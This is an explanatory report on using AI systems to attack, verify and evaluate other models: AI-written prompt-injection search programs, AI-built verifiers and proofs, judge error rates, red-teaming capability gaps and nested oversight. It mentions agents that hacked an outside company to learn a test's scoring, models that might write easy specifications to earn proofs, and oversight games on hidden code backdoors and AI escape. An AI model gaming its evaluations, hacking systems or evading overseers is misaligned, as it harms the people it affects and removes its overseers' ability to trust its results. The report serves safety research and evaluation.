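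Panfilov and others later applied the standard to their own defence. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) protect a model against prompt injection by learning how much attention each part of it should pay to untrusted text. They had GPT-5.6-Sol write 50 attack programs against the defended model, starting from the Claudini library. The most successful line of programs descended from the algorithm that Kimi K2.6 had written, so one AI system improved on another's work, as proposed in 2019.

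The researchers fixed the test cases, the computing budget and the definition of success in advance, which ruled out the tricks seen in Claudini. They also chose the winner by whether the model carried out the injected command, rather than by loss. This was essential, because the program with the lowest loss, 0.245 per token, succeeded in none of six development cases, while the one they selected had a loss of 0.344 and succeeded in three. A low average loss can hide a single token that the model is very unlikely to produce. If a target has 20 tokens, a loss of 0.245 could mean that the model gives 19 of them a probability of 100% and the last a probability of 0.7%, which is enough to stop the attack.

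On 200 new cases from two benchmarks, the selected program needed about three times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate against the new defence as against the undefended model or an older defence. But with the full budget, it still succeeded in 90% of the cases from one of the benchmarks. Measuring the computing an attack needs is more informative than measuring its success rate alone, because a developer can compare the cost of the extra computing with what an attacker stands to gain.

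A search for attacks on a strong defence can also fail because it lacks partial successes to learn from. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to write injections. An attacker trained against the new defence succeeded against it in 3% of new cases, while one trained against the older, weaker defence succeeded against the new one in 10%. The minimum bar should therefore include attacks developed on weaker systems, for the same reason that the DeepMind group trained its failure predictor on weaker agents.

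The computation required rises steeply with model size. These searches used GPT-OSS-20B, which activates about 3 billion parameters for each token. For Llama 3.3, which uses all 70 billion, Shilov and colleagues raised the budget fifty-fold, to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per attack, which limited them to 20 cases. The attack succeeded in 12 cases against the undefended model, 7 against the new defence and 6 against the older one. The difference between the two defences is too small to rank them. These attacks reused the program written for the smaller model. A new search on Llama, testing 50 programs on six cases each, would take up to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 3 × 10¹⁹ for the original search.

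## AI systems that build verifiers and proofs

AI systems now write verifiers as well as attacks. One of these verifiers, vibecheck, came second of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on a series of papers that goes back to 2018.

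| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Results marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck (2nd) | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum (11th) | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox (12th) | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

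In all, vibecheck settled 3,108 properties and α,β-CROWN 3,164. It also came second in a smaller track of less popular benchmarks.

Like the attack programs in Claudini, vibecheck mostly combines published methods. It uses bound propagation with adjustable lines under each ReLU, and two kinds of geometric shape (zonotopes and star sets) that record how values vary together, which a plain range can't do. It calls Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, for some problems. The developers describe its branch-and-bound solver, which runs on graphics processors, as "maybe new".

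Wehbe and Bak don't say in their description how closely they directed the work, but they brought a lot of expertise to it. Bak had already written nnenum and had helped to report on the competition since 2021. The field already had methods, thousands of test problems and a scoring system, so the agent had a clear target. The AI-written tool, vibecheck, settled more than twice as many properties as an updated nnenum that Wehbe and Bak also entered. That comparison somewhat overstates vibecheck's advantage, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and attempted about half as many benchmarks.

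The competition is good evidence that an AI system, guided by experts, can quickly build a verifier close to the best available. It is weaker evidence of how well the verifier would work on networks outside the competition. The benchmarks were public before the teams submitted their tools, many of the benchmarks had appeared in earlier years, and the organisers want to reduce tuning to the benchmarks in future. The zero in the last column is also weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, for reasons given below.

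### Writing the rules for bounding an operation

A verifier needs a rule for each kind of operation in a network to turn bounds on the operation's input into bounds on its output. Researchers call such a rule an abstract transformer (unrelated to the transformer architecture of language models). Each new operation needs a new rule, and a single mistake in a rule can invalidate every proof that uses it. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write these rules.

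Their main example is HardSigmoid, a function that outputs 0 when *x* is at most −3, 1 when *x* is at least 3, and *x*/6 + 1/2 in between. They chose it because nobody had published a DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for every input range. DeepPoly is a widely used format in which each rule must supply two fixed limits on the output and two straight lines, one that never rises above the function and one that never falls below it.

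The model receives the definition of the function, the grammar of a small language for writing such rules, and two finished examples. It proposes several candidate rules. A parser catches errors such as unmatched brackets, and a second model tries to repair them. ProveSound, a program that uses the general-purpose solver Z3, then either proves that a candidate is sound for every possible input range or returns a range on which it fails.

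For ranges that extend below −3 and above 3, Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, proposed a single line, rising from 0 at the lower end of the range to 1 at the upper end, as both floor and ceiling. On the range from −4 to 4, this line is *x*/8 + 1/2. The function outputs 1 at *x* = 3, where the proposed ceiling is only 0.875, and 0 at *x* = −3, where the proposed floor is 0.125. The rule is therefore unsound, and the solver returned this range as a counterexample.

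Knowing only that a rule is unsound gives the model little idea of whether it is getting closer. Gu and colleagues therefore compute a cost. For each failing range, their program samples some points, measures how far the true output lies outside the proposed bounds, and multiplies this by a weight that is larger where the function is steeper. The largest product over all the points and ranges is the cost:

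*cost = max of (weight × distance outside the bounds)*

On the range from −4 to 4, the largest distance is 0.125 and the weight there is about 0.114, so their product is about 0.014. The range from −5 to 4 gives 0.023, the highest value among the three ranges in the example, so that is the candidate's cost.

The next prompt contains the best candidate so far, its cost and the ranges on which it failed. A new candidate replaces it only if the cost falls by more than 0.0001. The search ends when the solver proves a candidate sound or the program runs out of attempts. On the range from −4 to 4, for example, the lines (*x* + 3)/7 and (*x* + 4)/7 are sound bounds because HardSigmoid stays between them.

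Gu and colleagues also prove that the search must reach a sound rule after finitely many improvements. Starting from 0.023, the search can improve by more than 0.0001 at most 230 times. But the theorem assumes that the model keeps finding improvements, which is not guaranteed.

### How good the rules were

GPT-5 wrote a sound HardSigmoid rule without any counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed considerably more. Stronger models depended less on the feedback, though GPT-5 did need it for harder functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses.

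The researchers then tested GPT-5's rules by measuring the share of correctly classified images that a verifier could prove robust with them. For ReLU and HardTanh, the rules did exactly as well as expert-written ones. The other functions in the table had no expert rule for comparison.

| Function | Images proved robust, by network |
|---|---|
| HardSigmoid | 100% on both networks |
| GELU | 94% to 100% on four networks |
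| ReLU6 | 100% and 45% |
| ELU | 14% |
| HardSwish | 12% |

A low figure could mean that the rule is loose or that the network isn't robust. The cost doesn't distinguish between these because it measures only unsoundness. A HardSigmoid rule that always bounded the output between 0 and 1 would have a cost of zero and prove very little.

Z3 can't handle GELU, ELU or the ordinary sigmoid function, so the researchers checked the rules for those functions by hand, and they appear to have missed a mistake. As its input rises, GELU falls to about −0.17 near *x* = −0.75 and then rises. Their description of the GELU rule assumes that the function never falls, so it takes the values at the two ends of the input range as the lowest and highest outputs. For inputs from −2 to 1, those values are about −0.05 and 0.84, so a rule that works as described would exclude some of the function's actual outputs.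 A verifier using those limits could declare a false specification proved.

### Choosing where to split

AI can also help a verifier while it runs. In branch-and-bound, the verifier has to choose which undecided ReLU to split next. There are at most 1,024 parts to check if good choices settle every case after ten levels of splitting, but there may be more than a million if poor choices require twenty. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on rules of thumb to limit the number of parts. Researchers continue to propose better ones, as in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

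A developer can train a model to make this choice from the record of earlier proofs. She doesn't need to trust the model, because the verifier still has to prove the property in both halves of every split. A bad choice slows the verifier down but can't produce a false proof. For the same reason, the network that supplied dual variables to the DeepMind group's verifier in 2018 couldn't produce one either.

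### Letting an untrusted system find the proof

The general principle in these cases is that an untrusted system can use any method to search for a proof, as long as a small, trusted program checks the result. If the search goes wrong, the engineer may miss a proof, but she won't accept a false one.

The principle works for ordinary software too. Suppose a program sets *x* to 3 and then repeatedly adds 7, and an engineer wants to prove that *x* never equals 700. The engineer can use remainders, since checking every value would never end. *x* always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 700 leaves a remainder of 0, so *x* never equals 700. The fact about the remainder of *x* is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. "*x* is positive" is also an invariant, but it is too weak to rule out 700.

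In *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests an invariant, and an existing verifier checks whether the invariant always holds and whether the desired property follows from it. The property counts as proved only if both checks succeed. The first check is essential because almost anything follows from a false assumption.

The researchers tried nine language models on 866 programs. The verifier confirmed 342 of the invariants suggested by Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, and 710 of those suggested by GPT-5.2, the strongest. The weaker models found fewer useful invariants, but their mistakes did not put the verifier's conclusions at risk. With GPT-5.2's help, the verifier settled 21 programs that it couldn't settle alone within 60 seconds. When the limit was 500 seconds, the help let it settle only one more program than it could alone. The researchers also tested a separate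 set of hard programs, none of which the verifier could settle alone in ten minutes, and it settled 24 of them with GPT-5.2's suggestions.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Only 7 of the suggested invariants were wrong, but another 19 repeated the property to be proved, which doesn't make the proof easier even if the property is true.

The most striking use of the principle so far is in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.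 Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, but the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) also reports a successful computer check of a later version with only 76,000 lines.

A mathematician can accept the result without trusting Claude or following the argument. She only needs to trust Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks each step, and confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the statement and its definitions takes far less reading than checking the proof.

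### Proof certificates for neural networks

A verifier can make its own results checkable in the same way. If it finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If it reports that none exists, it has to supply a proof certificate that others can check.

The tiny network from the section on proofs shows what a certificate contains. Its output *y* is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, and the specification is *y* ≤ 1.5. Suppose there were a counterexample, so that *y* − 1.5 was above zero. The verifier splits the problem at *x* = 0. In the half where *x* is positive or zero, *y* equals *x*. Since *x* is at most 1, the quantity 1 − *x* can't be negative. Adding the two quantities gives

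*(1 − x) + (x − 1.5) = −0.5*

Neither quantity on the left can be negative, so their sum can't be −0.5, and this half contains no counterexample. In the other half *y* equals −*x*, and the sum (*x* + 1) + (−*x* − 1.5) is again −0.5.

The certificate records the split and, for each half, the multiplier applied to each condition before adding them (here always 1). A larger network needs more splits and less convenient multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but a checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the result is negative and that the splits cover every case.

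The checker is also a program and may contain errors. An earlier checker for Marabou, a widely used verifier, was written in C++ and did its arithmetic with rounded numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic. They used Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, to write the new checker and prove that whenever it accepts a certificate, the conditions it was given have no solution. They did not need to prove anything about Marabou, whose code is far too complex for such a proof.

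They tested the checker on 456 certificates for two kinds of small network, and it accepted them all.

| Networks | ReLUs | Certificates | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Certified checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking a proof is normally much quicker than finding it, as the C++ checker shows, but the certified checker took more than four times as long as the search. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing numbers in simple lists, which makes proofs about the program easier but slows it down. Better data structures might help considerably. For now, the method works only on small problems. The researchers left out 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more, and turned off some of Marabou's optimisations because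 the checker couldn't verify the steps they produced.

The theorem about the checker also starts from a list of equations and limits that describe the network. If the program that translates the network into this list makes a mistake, a valid certificate can apply to the wrong network.

### Testing the verifiers

VNN-COMP 2026 did not require certificates, although its organisers hope to require them eventually. Anyone who relies on vibecheck's 1,947 proofs therefore has to trust a large program that Claude wrote, unlike the mathematicians who accepted Claude's proof in Lean. Users also have to trust human-written verifiers that don't produce certificates, and the proofs from those can be just as wrong. Developers test all these programs for mistakes.

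The most direct way to test a verifier is to give it a problem with a known answer. The competition has 100 such problems, which are networks built from logic puzzles. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 50 from puzzles with a solution, which gives the network a counterexample, and 50 from puzzles with no solution. A verifier that reports a proof for any of the first 50 must contain an error. But these networks are very different from image classifiers, so a verifier could pass this test and still make errors on other kinds of layer. SoundnessBench, with its planted counterexamples, covers convolutional layers like those in image classifiers.

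A developer can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value the network computes falls within the bounds the verifier has derived. A single value outside the bounds reveals an error in the verifier, even if its final answer is right.

The competition compares the answers of different tools, but this can miss false proofs because the organisers treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound because the samples may miss the worst case. SobolBox still got credit for 204 such answers, and the organisers marked only two of its results incorrect.

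So a clean record doesn't prove that vibecheck is sound. Incorrect results also don't necessarily mean that a tool produces false proofs, because the organisers count missing counterexamples as incorrect too. Agate, which finished last with 955 incorrect results, had a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist, which would catch a false proof even when every other tool missed the counterexample.

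Rounding causes errors that are harder to spot. Computers usually store a network's numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Suppose part of a network computes (*x* + 1) − *x*. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier could prove that it stays above 0.5. But when the program runs in the 32-bit format with *x* = 16,777,216, it outputs 0. If it subtracted *x* from itself first and then added 1, it would output 1. Different chips and software libraries may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

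Most rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when an output lies very close to the specified limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside *S*, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within *S*. They still allowed the output to miss by up to 0.0001, but did not count such a borderline counterexample against another tool's proof.

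A better solution is to include rounding in the proof. PyRAT's developers designed it to do this when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as the program a computer will run, with its rounding, instead of as an idealised formula. The Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic, which prevents rounding errors in the checking, but its conclusion is about the idealised network and doesn't account for rounding when the network runs.

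### From a proved network to a safe system

Even a correct proof about a neural network covers only the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Engineers usually want to know something about the world, such as whether a car will stay on the road. A talk published by the Topos Institute (2025) describes the proofs needed to connect the two. One shows that the network meets a condition on its inputs and outputs. Another shows that this condition implies a meaningful property of the controller, such as steering left when the car drifts too far right. A third shows that a car with such a controller stays on the road, given assumptions about wind, speed and sensors.

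Systems such as Lean and Imandra are well suited to the third proof. They can't practically handle the first on their own, because networks are huge and have no clearly meaningful parts that a person could reason about separately. The talk leaves open which tools should handle the second. AI systems could help with all three, since a trusted program can check each proof however it was found.

No such program can check whether the engineer asked for the right thing. Mathematicians agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody has proved it, but there is no agreed formal statement of what makes an answer harmless. Even a precise specification can be wrong. If an engineer requires a collision-avoidance network to warn of any aircraft within one kilometre, but pilots need two kilometres to turn away, a proof can show that the network meets the requirement even if its warnings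 come too late. An AI system could draft the specification as well, but if its developers reward it for finished proofs, it may learn to write specifications that make the proofs easy.

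## When the findings of an AI evaluator can be trusted

Few findings about language models are as easy to check as a proof or a formal counterexample. An auditor may report that a model flattered a user, or that it did nothing wrong in 2,000 conversations, and the developer must decide whether to believe the report. That decision matters a great deal if each generation of AI systems helps to test the next, as Kohli and colleagues proposed.

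According to the argument for bootstrapping, people have to establish trust in a model unaided only once. They test one model until they trust it, then use it to help test a more capable model that they might not have been able to test alone. If that model passes, it helps them test the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this chain "nested scalable oversight".

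Trusting the findings of an AI evaluator (the auditor, the judge or both) depends on three premises. The first is that people can check what the evaluator reports. The second is that it can find flaws in a model more capable than itself. The third is that it doesn't make the same mistakes as that model, because it would accept any shared mistakes as correct.

### False alarms and missed failures

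Suppose an auditor produces 10,000 transcripts and the target fails in 1% of them. The judge detects 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the other transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No failure | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 392 flagged transcripts, or 24%, show a real failure, because harmless transcripts outnumber failures 99 to 1 and the judge wrongly flags a small share of them. The flagged share also overstates the failure rate, at 3.9% instead of 1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same problem in content moderation, where false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare.

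A developer who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *q* the flagged share. *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Every flag is either a detected failure or a false alarm, so

*q = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)*

Solving for *p* gives

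*p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*

In the example, this is (0.0392 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03), or 0.01, which is the true rate.

To measure *TPR* and *FPR*, people have to label some real failures and some harmless transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval from these labels. In one of its examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten percentage points wide, which is far too wide for a failure rate near 1%. The same 392 flags would imply a failure rate of 2.1% if *FPR* were 2% instead of 3%, and a negative rate if it were 4%. The developer would need about 4,500 labelled harmless transcripts to know *FPR* to within half a percentage point.

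For failures this rare, a developer who only wants to know the rate may do better without the judge. People who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts can estimate a 1% failure rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, but if they use those 500 labels to measure *FPR* instead, the corrected estimate is accurate only to within about 1.7 points.

The judge is more useful as a filter. People can read the 392 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000 and confirm 95 real failures. They then know that the target failed at least 95 times, but not how many failures the judge missed.

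*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the problem patterns in agents handling real transactions. If a judge catches a fifth of failures, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of cases, the true failure rate is about 50%. This is a rough illustration, because the paper's figure counts kinds of problem, while the calculation needs the share of individual failures the judge catches. When a judge flags nothing, the target may be safe or the judge may be unable to recognise its failures, and only human labels can show which.

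### Judging the output of attacks

Researchers usually validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, where it tends to agree well with people, but attacks produce stranger text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. People labeled 6,642 responses by whether the model had gone along with a harmful request, and the judges then rated a selection of 2,746, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't help. For one judge, the AUROC on responses from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

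These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect. To save labour, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and the fifth judge had misclassified every harmless response that remained. Judges would score higher if tested on all the responses an attack produces. But a study that relies on one judge counts these flagged responses as successes, so it matters a good deal that other judges can't distinguish real successes from false ones.

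False alarms distort results most for attacks that make many attempts. The best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Even if a judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts. In one comparison of attacks, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the results were corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

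Judges also differ widely in how many harmful responses they miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier trained for the task with three general language models. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. The general models' flags were correct 81% to 94% of the time, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. If 400 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the classifier would find about 390 and the worst general model about 24. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by choosing a judge that misses most harmful responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring the same outputs and found that the choice of method changed which of two models looked more robust.

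A judge is also a model, so it can be attacked. Gao used a gradient attack on the classifier to reverse 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents that hacked an outside company during an OpenAI test seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test scored them.

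### Why each new target needs new labels

The correction formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the labelled transcripts as in the others. This assumption can fail when the target changes. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* describes a model that responds to a confusing attack with invented nonsense, which a judge may mistake for harmful instructions. Another model might return nothing, which no judge would flag. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2026) shows that a judge can overstate one system's attack success rate while understating another's.

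Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's quality can vary between targets. On biology questions, the difference *TPR − FPR* for one judge was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The formula divides by this difference. When it is 0.92, as in the worked example, an error of one point in *q* shifts the estimated failure rate by 1.1 points. At 0.09, the same error shifts it by about 11 points. When Fiedler reused one model's labels to correct the other's score, the result could rank the worse model higher and give that wrong ranking a narrow confidence interval.

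Another method avoids the division. People label a random sample of the target's transcripts. The developer subtracts their failure rate from the judge's on that sample, then subtracts the result from the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 3.9% of all transcripts. In a sample of 500, it flags 20 and people find 5 failures. The judge is 3 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 0.9%. The labeled transcripts must come from the model under test, so labels for an earlier model can't be reused. Bootstrapping therefore still needs people after the first model. They have to label new transcripts for every generation, or at least enough to show that the judge's error rates have not changed.

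### Testing a more capable model

Even a judge that made no errors would be of little use if the auditor couldn't make the target fail. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how attack success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. They trained the attackers not to refuse the work, then tested more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers tried 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human testers, such as role-play and gradual escalation. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a request succeeded.

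The researchers measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores *a* and the target *t*, the gap is

*gap = ln( a/(1 − a) ) − ln( t/(1 − t) )*

For a typical target, the attack success rate *s* roughly follows

*ln( s/(1 − s) ) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79*

By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam succeeds on 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 60%, and 8% against a target that scores 80%. Where the difference in scores was largest in the data, no attacker succeeded on more than 20% of requests.

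Attacks may succeed less often against more capable models partly because those models are safer, not only because weak attackers are poor at finding their flaws. Newer models have often had better safety training as well as higher exam scores. But stronger attackers succeeded more often against the same targets, so at least some of the weak attackers' failures happened because they missed flaws that existed.

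The numbers are less certain than the trend. Panfilov and colleagues scored the attacks with the HarmBench classifier, one of the four judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They also counted an attack as successful if any of 25 attempts worked, which makes false alarms more likely. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers, probably because of heavy safety training. The study covers only attacks that work by persuasion, and the attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social science subjects. A search program doesn't have to persuade the target, so a weaker model that writes good search programs might do better than these results suggest.

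According to the formula, bootstrapping works better when the model being tested is only slightly more capable than the model testing it. An attacker that scores 75% would succeed on about 22% of requests against a target that scores 80%, compared with 31% against a target that also scores 75%. A company can usually keep the gap small by testing each new model with the previous one.

People can't close the gap in that way. Panfilov and colleagues treated a human tester as an attacker that scores 89.8% on the exam and predicted that human testing will become less effective as models pass that level. But an exam score is a poor measure of a person's ingenuity, and human testers can apply a trick that works on one request to others, which the four automated methods don't do. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people found attacks that automated search had missed.

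### Oversight over several steps

Engels and colleagues studied evaluation as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to evade it. They had models play four games against one another in both roles, and used the results to give each model an Elo rating for each role. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one she loses. The researchers plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines to the data to estimate how well oversight would work against an evader whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

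| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. The other figures are low, but they are estimates for a wide gap in capability, not counts of games won. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest evaders succeeded only about half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate seems to come from extrapolating to models stronger than any that played. More capable models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid their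 flaws better.

The estimates already allow for intermediate models. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, if an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an evader of equal general capability, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role, then an evader 400 points more capable cancels the advantage and the overseer wins half the time. Two steps work best in this example. The overseer vets a model 200 points above itself, which then vets the final one. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With ten steps of 40 points, each step succeeds 89% of the time, but all ten succeed only 31% of the time.

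If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable model, splitting a gap into more steps lowers the chance of success. One step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 6% of the time. Bootstrapping therefore needs both small gaps between models and a task where evaluation is easier than evasion at equal capability.

Real audits may give the evaluator such an advantage. An auditor can roll back a conversation and try again, and a developer can inspect the target's activations, neither of which the games allowed. But the evading models had been told to play a role, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might be better at deceiving. Engels and colleagues also note that real steps may depend on one another in ways their calculation leaves out.

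### Mistakes that models share

Even a strong evaluator will miss a flaw if it makes the same mistake as the target. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so their measure removes the agreement one would expect by chance from models with that accuracy:

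*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two models agree on 80% of questions and chance would give 60%, their similarity is 0.5. A value of zero means that their mistakes overlap no more than those of independent models. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, not just their top choices.)

In one study, nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models to exam questions, using their own knowledge instead of an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, since capable models resemble capable judges, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct,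 compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

Using a judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI evaluators will become less independent of the models they test just as people come to rely on these evaluators more.

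*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a judge that chooses the same wrong answer as the target will mark it correct, whatever the reason they match. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both used results from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

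Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that relies on its own answers will mark a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. In bootstrapping, where the target is usually the better model, some of the reported failures will therefore be the judge's mistakes.

All of this evidence comes from exam questions, and two models that get the same chemistry facts wrong won't necessarily miss the same kind of deception. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this more directly, because its judges decided whether responses were harmful. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

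### How misses add up

Suppose that in each generation there is a 5% chance that the new model has a serious flaw and its evaluator misses it. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, developers would have to reduce the chance in each generation to about 0.5%.

A second evaluator can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it misses the same flaws:

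| Second evaluator | Both miss a flaw, per generation | At least one such miss in ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| Misses 5% of flaws, independently of the first | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Misses 60% of the flaws that the first misses | 3% | 26% |
| Misses every flaw that the first misses | 5% | 40% |

If all ten generations of evaluators share one blind spot, their misses tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one miss falls below 40%. But no later evaluator will discover a flaw that an earlier one missed because of that blind spot.

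The calculation also assumes that one miss doesn't make the next more likely, which is doubtful if the missed flaw affects how the model evaluates others. For example, a model that has learned to excuse deception could pass a deceptive successor. But not every serious flaw makes a model a worse evaluator, and developers can retest older models when they have better tools. The 40% figure illustrates how quickly a small risk accumulates, and the risk for a real series of models could be higher or lower.

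### What can reduce the risk

Developers can combine evaluators from different companies, and the table shows how much this could help if the evaluators' misses are close to independent. But developers should measure how often the evaluators miss the same problems instead of assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes. Evaluators of very different kinds might share fewer misses. For example, a small classifier that reads the target's activations uses different evidence than a language model that reads its answers.

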